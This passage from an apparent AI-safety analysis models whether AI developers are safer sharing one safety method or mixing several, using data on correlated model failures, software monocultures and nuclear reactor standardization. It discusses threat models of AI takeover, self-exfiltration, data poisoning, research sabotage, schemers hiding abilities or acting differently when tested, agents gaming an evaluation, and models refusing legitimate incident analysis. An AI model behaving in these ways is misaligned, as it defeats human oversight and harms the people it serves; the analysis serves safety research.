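In *iterated amplification*, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals. Both have a high safety tax, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept it. They may also count too few failure modes for iterated amplification, since they write that it could also suffer from deception and collusion. Every method except Scientist AI can fail because alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

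The advice assumes that harm occurs only if every layer fails, which is an all-failure criterion with layers in place of developers. Suppose a system already has one layer that fails with probability 0.05, and its developer can add one of two others:

- A similar layer also fails with probability 0.05, and its failures have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first.
- A dissimilar layer fails with probability 0.10, with a correlation of 0.1.

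Both layers fail together with probability 0.041 in the first case and 0.012 in the second. Using the dissimilar layer therefore makes joint failure about three and a half times less likely, even though that layer is twice as likely to fail on its own.

Now suppose two developers have one layer each. Developer 1 uses the original layer, and developer 2 picks one of the other two. The chance that at least one of them fails is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.041 ≈ 0.06 if developer 2 picks the similar layer, and 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.012 ≈ 0.14 if it picks the dissimilar one. The probabilities and correlations are the same as before, but the less correlated method is now clearly worse instead of clearly better. Dung and Mai's advice applies to separate developers only if a safe developer can act as a backup for an unsafe one.

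Developers can share methods with each other and still combine unlike methods inside each system. All five could adopt the same pair of dissimilar layers. Each would then fail with probability 0.012, and the chance that at least one fails would be between 0.012 and 0.056, depending on how correlated their failures are (assuming the correlation isn't negative). Even 0.056 is lower than the 0.085 for the standard with one layer. In practice, though, nobody has shown that all these methods can work in one system.

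### Whether safe developers can contain a failure

The right damage function for AI depends largely on what safe developers can do once another developer has failed. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers a contest between a hostile AI capable of taking over and defensive systems of similar ability. It argues that if the attacker can win in one area that is sufficient for a takeover, such as biological weapons, the defenders' strength in every other area is worthless. It rates biology as strongly favoring attack at present.

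Defenders also have to obey the law, while a hostile system can spread to any server it can break into and pay people with stolen money. A private security company can do little outside its clients' networks, and a police force can act only in its own territory and only after somebody has broken a law. People may also not trust a safe AI enough to let it respond with full force. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives this as one reason to expect good systems to fail against bad ones in many scenarios.

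A minority of bad systems can also do lasting damage without open conflict. Nardo's examples include leaking secrets, poisoning the data used to train later models, and sabotaging research, where corrupting 5% of the work might be enough.

A reply to Nardo gives a way to test whether danger is convex in a particular case, by comparing a 50% chance that all of a company's AI is misaligned with the certainty that half of it is. If a fully misaligned deployment would copy itself out of the company 30% of the time, the first option has a 15% risk, so the second is safer only if its risk is below 15%. According to the reply, halving the misaligned AI's opportunities to act probably does little. It cites two researchers who thought that doubling the length of a deployment barely changes its safety if the auditing budget grows in proportion. The larger benefit would come from honest models that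 are better at catching the others, but it is uncertain whether this is enough to halve the risk.

Nardo nevertheless thinks it more likely that one good system is enough for safety than that one bad system is enough for catastrophe. An honest model that does its best on tests can reveal abilities that schemers are hiding. It can also point out a hidden flaw in code, which people can check once they know where to look. But these benefits come from models working side by side in one company. A safe model at one developer ordinarily can't see a rival's code or test results, so the argument is weaker when applied to the choice between a common method and a mix across developers.

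The safe developers have some advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. The first failures may also involve fairly weak systems. A model that will be replaced within months might act before it is strong enough to win, and a failed attempt would alert everyone else.

There has been one small real case of containment. In July 2026 a group of autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend before the company shut them out. At the time, the company did not know which model powered the agents.

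The defenders also used AI, which raised the first alarm and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But when Hugging Face gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also describes. If every available model had used the same safeguards, the analysis would have been slower. That counts in favor of a mix of safety methods when safe developers must step in to help. Still, this was a break-in at a single company, and success against these agents is only weak evidence that defenders could stop much stronger systems.

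The known options for countering a rogue AI that has spread around the world are drastic. A 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer examines three that the United States could use: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI sent against the rogue AI. All three might not work and could do a great deal of damage.

In the five-developer example, suppose each safe developer independently has the same chance of containing all the failures, and a catastrophe happens if none of them succeeds. At ρ_S = 0.8, the mix is better if that chance is above about 48%. This requirement is stricter than it sounds, because when one developer has failed, four others independently attempt containment, and at 48% each, all four attempts fail only about 7% of the time.

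The attempts probably aren't independent, since whatever makes a system hard for one developer to stop makes it hard for the others. If they are completely dependent, either any single safe developer can contain the failures or no number of them can, and nobody knows which. The mix is then better only for someone at least 91% sure that containment is possible. The required confidence is high because the mix lowers the chance of total failure by only three percentage points, while partial failure, which leaves some developers safe, occurs about 37% of the time with the mix and 5% with the standard. If the common method were no safer than the methods in the mix, with p_S = 0.10, the required confidence would drop to about 76%.

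## What changes when adoption affects reliability or developers can learn first

So far, each method has had a fixed failure rate and developers have chosen only once. Neither assumption fits AI very well. A method that everyone uses draws more attention from attackers, which can make it more dangerous, and from researchers, which can make it safer. Developers will also probably see minor incidents before their systems can cause a catastrophe, and what they learn from them can make a mix of methods the better choice even when one failure is enough for disaster.

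### How much wide use could raise the failure rate

Suppose a common method fails with probability 0.05 when one developer uses it and more often when all five do. The alternative is an independent mix with p_M = 0.10 and a U of 0.41. A fully correlated standard has a U equal to p_S, so wide use could raise p_S from 0.05 to 0.41, about eightfold, before the mix had a lower U. With correlations of 0.8 for the standard and 0.1 for the mix, p_S could still rise to about 0.27 before that happened.

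The ceiling of 0.41 can be explained in terms of attacks. Suppose attackers make five independent attempts, each with a 0.10 chance of breaking the method it targets. If developers use a mix of five methods, attackers try each method once, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If developers all use the same method, all five attempts target it, and the chance is still 0.41. Standardization therefore exactly breaks even when the same attacks all move to one method. If the common method is better and each attempt has a 0.05 chance of success, attackers need about ten attempts to reach 0.41.

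A bigger prize might well attract twice as many attacks, but repeated attacks on one method probably aren't independent, since a defense that stops one will often stop the next.

Adoption can also be partial. Suppose each additional user adds 0.0625 to the failure probability of a fully correlated common method, and the other developers have independent methods that fail with probability 0.10:

| Users of the common method | Its failure probability | Expected failures | U |
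|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.332 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.300 |

Each new user lowers U, even though the fifth developer to join triples its own failure probability and makes the other four less safe. In general, another user lowers U if it raises the method's failure probability p by less than p_M × (1 − p). But a developer that cares mainly about its own failures would leave this standard once several others had joined, so the standard would last only if someone enforced it. The expected number of failures would also more than triple.

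### The software monoculture debate

Computer security researchers have debated a similar question for more than twenty years. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows put national infrastructure at risk. Worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

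Popularity can also attract attacks. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Aucsmith, Geer argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktop computers drew a near-monopoly of the attacks. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an example from earlier work by Adam O'Donnell, in which Windows has 85% of the market, the Mac has 4%, and a fifth of attacks on Macs succeed. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible will ignore Macs unless Windows stops more than 99% of attacks. Windows could therefore be about 20 times harder to break into than the Mac and still receive every attack.

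O'Donnell also estimated that Macs would become the more profitable target for attackers once they made up 16% of all computers, if virus scanners on PCs were 80% effective and no Mac user had one (TUAW, *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf*, 2011). This is roughly the share f at which f = 0.2 × (1 − f), where 0.2 is the fraction of attacks that the PC scanners miss.

Arce's own model lets users leave an insecure platform. In equilibrium, a platform's vulnerability is inversely proportional to the square of its market share, so a platform with nine times its rival's share must be 81 times less vulnerable. Arce's figures for 2016 give Windows about 12 times the Mac's share of personal computers, which would make it nearly 150 times less vulnerable. That is hard to believe, and the model probably leaves out much of what keeps a platform popular.

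For AI developers, these arguments apply mainly to misuse. A jailbreak that works on every leading model is worth more to a criminal than one that works on a single model. A misaligned system, by contrast, is subject to whatever safety method its developer chose, so wide use of a method doesn't make that method more likely to fail.

Critics of the 2003 report replied that diversity has drawbacks. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines save money by standardizing on a few types of aircraft, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) added that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. A critic quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* expected attackers to follow users to any alternative that became popular, as they did in the early 1990s, when the Mac had a larger market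 share.

One of the report's co-authors later accepted much of this. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still considers monocultures dangerous but finds three flaws in the original argument:

- Computers with the same software still differ in their settings, updates and networks. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Expertise is scarce, and one system that experts have secured is much safer than two that less skilled people have set up.
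- Two or three varieties provide little diversity, and an attacker can get into a mixed network through its weakest part.

The Storm worm shows that ρ_S can be far below 1 even when everyone uses the same product. The point about the weakest part restates the any-failure criterion, whereas Geer and colleagues worried mostly about every computer in a society stopping at once. Some of their disagreement is therefore about which outcome to minimize.

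The US Air Force faced the choice when it decided to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. In 2007 it sponsored a workshop on the risks, and *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions. The participants thought that most successful attacks probably exploited configuration mistakes. Experts can get one configuration right, but if every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly get one wrong. An attacker may need only that one machine, because other computers on the network trust it.

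The workshop therefore supported the common standard, but it expected attackers to turn to programming flaws in the shared software. To counter this, it proposed *automated diversity*, in which each computer runs the same program with its internal layout randomly rearranged, so an attack built for one copy usually fails on another. The protection is incomplete because a blocked break-in often still crashes the program, and some attacks still get through. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends combining a common standard with automated diversity as sensible. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a common safety test for which each developer keeps its own secret questions.

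Measuring the benefit of diversity is also difficult. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) give this as the reason why software diversity is no cure-all.

### When wide use makes a method safer

When more developers use a method, more people can look for its flaws. Suppose a method has a 0.20 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and each developer that uses it has a 0.30 chance of finding the flaw in time to fix it. A developer that is the only user of its method then fails with probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. If five developers share the method, search independently and tell each other what they find, all five fail with probability 0.20 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.034, and otherwise none does.

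| Arrangement | Each developer's failure probability | U |
|---|---|---|
| Five methods, each with its own independent flaw | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| One method, findings pooled | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| One method, findings kept private | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| One method, nobody looks | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Pooling findings cuts the standard's U to about a sixth of its original value. If developers keep their findings private, the search barely lowers U, because the flaw causes a catastrophe unless all five developers find it. Even an unchecked standard has a lower U than the mix, but its expected number of failures is 1.0, compared with 0.70 for the mix.

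Developers might search less for flaws when they expect others to do it. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used open-source encryption program, shows that popularity doesn't guarantee reliability. Anyone could read the code, but Geer calls openness "no talisman against error" in an essay that Schneier (2014) quotes in *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures*. Geer also thinks nobody would have known about the flaw if the code had been closed.

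A shared safety measure can itself cause a failure. In July 2024, the company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) reports that airlines canceled nearly 7,000 flights and some emergency call systems went down. If all AI developers updated a common monitoring system on the same day, a bad update could disable monitoring everywhere. Updating one developer first would give the others a warning.

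The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related risk among businesses that use AI. When a few models support applications in medicine, finance and education, a fault in one model can spread to all of those applications.

Benefits that grow with adoption can also keep a good standard from getting started. Suppose a common method's failure probability is 0.15 with one user and falls by 0.025 with each further user, to 0.05 with five. A developer whose own method fails with probability 0.10 won't want to be the first or second to adopt it. Once three developers use it, the other two will want to join. The industry could therefore settle with nobody using the method or with all five using it, and an agreement to switch together might be enough to reach the second, better outcome.

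### Trying several methods before the critical round

Now suppose developers use weaker systems in a first round, followed by a critical round, and minor incidents in the first round reveal the quality of every method someone uses. As in the earlier example, each method independently has an even chance of being good, with a failure rate of 0.02, or bad, with a rate of 0.20.

If there are only two methods, A and B, splitting teaches developers nothing useful. Suppose they all start with A. Half the time it's good and they keep it. Otherwise they switch to B, which is good half the time. The probability that they enter the critical round with a good method is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If they split, they learn whether each method is good, but the probability that at least one is good is still 3/4.

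With a third method available, three developers who each try a different one will find a good one unless all three are bad, so the probability rises to 7/8. Three who share a method still have only a 3/4 chance, because if it turns out bad they must pick an untested replacement. If everyone then uses one method in the critical round, U is 0.059 when that method is good and 0.488 when it's bad. Trying different methods in the first round therefore lowers U in the critical round from 0.166 to 0.112.

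The developers get the same benefit if they start with only two of the three methods. If two use A and one uses B, and both methods turn out bad, everyone can switch to C, which is good half the time. The chance of ending with a good method is again 7/8.

This calculation assumes that the first round is harmless apart from minor incidents. If its failures can also be catastrophic, at the same rates, trying several methods has a cost. The expected number of developers using a bad method stays the same, but whenever the methods in use differ in quality, at least one developer is certain to be using a bad one. The table shows U for three developers and three methods:

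| First round | First round's U | Critical round's U | U over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use A | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.371 |
| Two use A, one uses B | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.357 |
| One each uses A, B and C | 0.295 | 0.112 | 0.364 |

The three-way split still beats sharing over the two rounds, but only by 0.007. The two-one split beats both because developers learn as much from it as from the three-way split, at less risk. This is consistent with the one-round proof that no mix can beat the better standard, because developers in that proof can't change methods after seeing the results.

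With five developers and five methods, the gain from mixing methods is even smaller. U over both rounds is 0.491 if all five developers start with the same method, 0.488 if one of them starts with a second method, and 0.501 if each starts with a different one. The useful mix here is close to a single standard, with four developers sharing a method and one trying another.

### Learning in nuclear power

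Economists have studied the same choice in the nuclear industry, where countries had to decide whether to build one reactor design or several. The usual reference is *Standardization, diversity and learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996). According to *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013), that paper explores the tradeoff between building different reactors to learn which design is best and building similar ones to get better at building a known design.

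*Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* (Rothwell, 2001) applies the idea to China, which was buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers at four sites. China bought several designs partly because of how it had to finance them. Rothwell suggests that this variety could still be the best way to experiment if China later settled on one design. But China would need a program for learning from the differences, and might have to run the plants for a while before choosing.

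The two-round model has the same tradeoff if evidence is patchy. Suppose each developer has only some chance of seeing an incident, or a convincing lack of incidents, that reveals its method's quality. Three developers with the same method then have three chances to learn about it, while three with different methods have one chance each. If they pool what they learn, the chance of entering the critical round with a good method is:

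| Chance that a developer learns its method's quality | All share one method | Three methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.568 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.875 |

When evidence is scarce, the advantage of trying several methods almost disappears.

Evidence from actual reactors mostly favors similarity. Lester (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, found that the United States lost a sizable amount of operating performance, partly because it had several types of light-water reactor (the kind cooled by ordinary water). French standardization helped performance. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that construction took less time, and so cost less, when the reactors a country was building were more alike. These studies measure cost and output, so they provide little evidence about how often a design melts down. They also don't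 show whether France would have found a better design by trying more of them.

Foray's *Diversité, sélection et standardisation* argues that diversity and standardization change in value as a technology develops, so policy should change too. This agrees with the model, in which variety is useful only while developers are still learning and can act on what they find.

### What removes the gain from a first-round mix

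The value of trying several methods first depends on warnings that arrive before a catastrophe. If catastrophes are the only evidence, a round without one raises the chance that a method is good from 50% to only 55% when one developer uses it, and to 65% when three do. Over both rounds, U is then 0.426 if the three developers share a method throughout, and 0.472 if they start with three methods and converge on one after a first round without a catastrophe.

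Developers may get no harmless warning of some dangers. A scheming model that waits until it can win would cause few incidents beforehand, so a method that failed to prevent scheming would look like a good one.

Slow switching also weakens the case for a mix of methods. If no developer can change methods before the critical round, U in that round is 0.295 after a three-way split and 0.273 after sharing one method. If the first round is harmless, the three-way split is better when the industry has at least a 29% chance of switching in time. If the first round can also be catastrophic, that chance must be at least about 75% for the two-one split to be better, and about 90% for the three-way split.

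The light-water reactor came to dominate nuclear power although people considered it inferior to other designs, according to an abstract by Robin Cowan quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011). The US Navy had developed it for submarines, and competing designs could not overcome its head start. Switching can be slow even when the fix is free. Geer and colleagues note that the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had issued a repair for six months earlier. An AI developer might similarly keep a method it knows to be poor because replacing it would mean retraining its models or delaying a release.

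Secrecy between developers can remove the entire gain. Suppose three developers each try a different method in a harmless first round but learn only their own results. Those with a good method keep it, and the others switch to one of the other two without knowing how it performed, so some move to a method that a rival already knows is bad. U in the critical round is then 0.174, compared with 0.112 if they share their results. Developers who all start with the same method and then choose replacements separately do about as well as the secretive ones, with a U of 0.172.

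There is some evidence that experience transfers poorly between organizations. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that building a reactor lowered the cost of later ones only when the same firm built the same model again. A survey of nuclear accidents and near-accidents from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that learning from them had been inconsistent, especially across national borders. AI developers have good reasons to keep incidents private, because they compete more directly than most electricity companies do and an incident report can reveal a weakness to customers and attackers.

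Finally, the gain disappears if developers can test methods without deploying them, because they can then standardize and still learn about the alternatives. Suppose all three developers use A in the first round while laboratory trials reveal the quality of B and C. U over both rounds is then 0.344, lower than for any split in the table above. If the trials finish before the first round and include A, U falls to 0.192, because developers begin with a good method seven times out of eight. Cowan and Foray made a similar point about technology in general, arguing that simulation and electronic networks make it affordable to maintain alternative designs for longer.

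A laboratory trial may not show how a method would perform in real use, though. Suppose every good method passes and half the bad ones do too. If all three developers then choose the same method from those that passed and go straight to the critical round, U is 0.206, compared with 0.112 after real use of all three methods. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could make the trials even less informative.

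## What is known about real correlations and quality gaps

Measuring ρ, p_S and p_M directly would require following hundreds of AI industries for ten years, some with a common safety method and some with a mix, and counting the catastrophes. Only one industry exists, so the evidence has to come from models that get test questions wrong, programs that compute the wrong result, and small models that misbehave on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). These failures are frequent and do little harm.

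### How often models make the same mistake

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 language models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair, they compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other. They then calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one was wrong.

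Some of this agreement is chance, since two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together, and certain wrong answers tempt everyone. The share to expect by chance is

expected share = [pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)] × h

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates. The bracket is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The factor h is how often two wrong answers to the same question agree, estimated from the other 36 models. The corrected score is

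κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

so 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both models are wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.6, the expected share is about 0.106. An observed share of 0.205 would then give a κ of 0.11.

Tieman and Markou measured how different two models are by compressing the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts with a file compressor. If two models write in similar patterns, compressing their answers together takes little more space than compressing one model's answers alone. A correction removes the part of the measure that depends only on which characters the models use. Average κ fell from 0.167 among the least different pairs to 0.086 among the most different. κ barely varied with how much the answers differed in meaning, at 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the furthest apart. After allowing for the models' abilities and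 for differences in meaning, pairs whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, though on six of them the result could be chance.

So even the most different pairs agreed more than chance would predict, with about half the excess agreement of the most similar pairs. But κ differs from ρ, even for test questions. Two models that fail on exactly the same questions have a ρ of 1, but with the numbers above their κ would be only 0.55, because they pick the same wrong answer just 60% of the time. A ρ of 0.3 would give a κ of 0.11. The κ for a given ρ also depends on h.

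The larger problem is that each trial in the study is one question, with thousands per model, while a trial for catastrophic failure is one developer over ten years. Whether a developer fails also depends on its security, its staff and what it lets its systems do. The 38 models also differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the study can't isolate the effect of sharing a safety method.

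### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with AI

Software experiments come closer to measuring ρ because they record only whether each program failed. The best known, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986, used the 27 missile-warning programs that Popov and colleagues later reused. Students wrote the programs separately, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

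In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated an earlier programming experiment with AI agents in place of students. Sixty-nine setups, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, each wrote one program from the original specification. The 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

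Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Among the 21 that did, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the programs had identical failures and two others matched each other. The usual mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

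Using different agent systems helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% had identical failures when both were written with the same agent system, compared with 55% when they were written with different systems. The programs with identical failures were written in all three languages.

Suppose each of five developers picks a program from the 48, and consider only the flaw that the 16 programs have in common:

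| Arrangement | At least one developer has the flaw | All five have it |
|---|---|---|
| All share one randomly chosen program | 33% | 33% |
| Each uses a different program | 88% | 0.3% |

The expected number of developers with the flaw is 1.7 either way. This is the same tradeoff as in the earlier models, but with a flaw found in a real experiment.

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers more tasks. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the researchers compared failures pair by pair. On the average problem, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%, and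 the typical excess over independence was also larger. Catastrophes may well begin in unusual conditions, so ordinary errors may understate how strongly catastrophic failures are correlated.

A majority vote among three programs from different models achieved only 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Using different models therefore reduces shared failure, but most of the dependence remains.

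These figures may also understate the overlap. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying error. The models were also fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about a related choice, whether to run several versions of a program or one good one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version, especially where failure is expensive. The usual arrangement is *two-out-of-three voting*, in which three programs each compute the answer and the system fails only if at least two do.

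Hatton accepted that the versions would not fail independently. According to *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000), his argument depends on two ratios: how much better a three-version system is than one ordinary version, and how much better a state-of-the-art version is than an ordinary one. Hatton thought the first ratio was larger and would grow as the required reliability rose.

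The student programs give some support for this. On average, a single program failed on 698 of a million inputs, and three voting together failed on 37, a 19-fold gain. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one at a time. The gain dropped to 7-fold with four removed, then rose to 59-fold with ten removed and 92-fold with fifteen. Removing the best programs instead mostly reduced the gain, from 15-fold to about 8-fold, before it rose again when few programs were left.

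A second experiment, by Eckhardt and others, suggests the opposite. It tested each of 20 programs on about 900,000 inputs, under six sets of conditions that included simulated sensor failures. Voting gave gains of only 2-fold to 5-fold in the four sets where single programs failed least, but 64-fold and 12-fold in the two where they failed most.

These figures also put limits on ρ. When exactly two of three programs fail on an input, one pair has failed together, and when all three fail, three pairs have. The chance that a random pair fails together is therefore between one third of the voting system's failure rate and the whole of it. Putting those limits into the definition of ρ gives the last column:

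| Programs | One program's failures per million | Three voting | Gain | ρ per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 student programs | 698 | 37 | 19-fold | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| The best 17 of them | 58 | 1 | 59-fold | 0.006 to 0.017 |
| Eckhardt's 20, condition with the largest gain | 6,387 | 100 | 64-fold | below 0.01 |
| Eckhardt's 20, condition with the fewest failures | 38 | 18 | 2-fold | 0.16 to 0.47 |
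| 48 programs by coding agents | 387 | 131 | 3-fold | 0.11 to 0.34 |

The evidence is mixed on whether better methods have more correlated failures. In the student data, the better programs had less correlated failures, but in Eckhardt's data, the condition with the fewest failures had the most correlated ones. The coding agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' did, but with a ρ at least twice as high. Littlewood and colleagues warn that neither of the older experiments was designed to answer this question. In their own preliminary modeling, dependence could rise or fall as versions improved, and they doubt that anyone can predict which will happen in a given case.

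Studies of language models also conflict. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, perhaps because they avoid the simple mistakes that weaker models share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Goel and colleagues that found errors becoming more alike as models became more capable. Both findings could be right for the tasks studied. Once the easy mistakes are gone, those that remain may be peculiar to each model or may come from problems that are hard for every model. Nobody knows which better describes AI safety methods, so it would be unwise to assume any particular failure correlation for a better shared method.

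### Why a vote doesn't apply to developers

Hatton's advice depends on combining the programs' outputs by vote. Three average student programs combined this way fail on 37 inputs per million, close to the 31 for a single program chosen from the best 15. Three ordinary versions are therefore better value if they cost less than one excellent version.

Three separate developers don't get this benefit, because each system acts without waiting for the other two to agree. As in the earlier result about dependence, the number of inputs on which at least one program fails, the number on which at least two fail and the number on which all three fail must add up to three times one program's failures, which is 2,095 for the student programs. Subtracting the 37 inputs on which at least two fail, and the 0 to 37 on which all three do, leaves between 2,022 and 2,058 inputs on which at least one fails.

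| Programs | One shared by three developers | Three different ones, voting | Three different ones, used separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 698 | 37 | 2,022 to 2,058 |
| Coding agents | 387 | 131 | 900 to 1,031 |

(Failures per million inputs. In the first and last columns, an input counts if any developer's program fails on it.)

Using diverse student programs instead of one shared program cuts failures to about a twentieth when the programs vote, but without a vote it nearly triples the number of inputs on which at least one fails. Ron and colleagues are right that diverse programs are useful in a voting system, but their data favor a shared program under the any-failure criterion.

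A mix of versions doesn't always beat the best single version, even with a vote. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination did better than the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

### Whether misbehavior coincides

All of these failures are honest errors. It matters more here whether models from different developers deceive, cheat or sabotage on the same occasions, and no study published in 2026 seems to have measured that. Ghanem notes a similar gap in software security, where one family of models may write a program, defend it and test it for weaknesses, but nobody has directly measured whether all three roles fail together.

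Ghanem proposes measuring how often an AI tester misses flaws written by a particular AI builder, then dividing by how often it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots. Researchers could adapt this test by giving models from five developers the same tempting situations and recording which models misbehave in each.

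Ghanem also calls this ratio ρ, but it isn't a correlation, and the two can differ greatly when failures are rare. The student programs failed together between 25 and 75 times as often as independence predicts, although their correlation was at most about 0.05. The ratio is high because independent failures this rare would almost never coincide, while the correlation is low because the other programs usually worked when one failed. Someone who takes a ratio of 25 to mean a correlation near 1 will badly underestimate the chance that at least one developer fails.

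A study of this kind would need many trials. If each model misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000 and ρ is 0.1, two given models misbehave in the same situation about once in 10,000. Seeing ten such cases would take about 100,000 situations. Automated tests could cover that many for minor misbehavior, but not for misbehavior that occurs only when a model is confident it isn't being tested.

### How much better the best methods are

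Quality gaps are easier to measure than correlations, at least for minor failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. Each method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined across several benchmarks. The best method closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in how success is measured).

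For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, after up to eight hours' work each. The last column is a rough conversion into the language of p, the misbehavior left by the human idea divided by the misbehavior left by the AI's method:

| Failure | Gap closed by best AI method | Gap closed by best human idea | Ratio of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | at most 68% | 1.8 |
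| Prompt injection | 79% | at most 15% | 4.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | at most 10% | 2.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | at most 23% | 1.3 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | at most 12% | 1.2 |

In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. For the other two failures, reward hacking and social bias, no human idea improved the score without making the model less capable.

The comparison favors the AI methods because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates its score, and because the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported method. The gains did carry over to larger models and to a benchmark that the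 agents never saw.

The quality gap between methods can be much smaller in a more realistic setting. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the distance between the early version's behavior and perfect behavior. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's method therefore left about 1.25 times as much misbehavior.

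On these figures, a good method leaves between a quarter and five-sixths as much misbehavior as its rival. The earlier example, in which the common method halved the failure probability, falls within that range. But the range covers only failures that have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures often have no benchmark for the agents to improve against. A method that halves sycophancy might do nothing about a model that waits for a chance to escape, and it could make matters worse if it mainly teaches the model to look good in tests.

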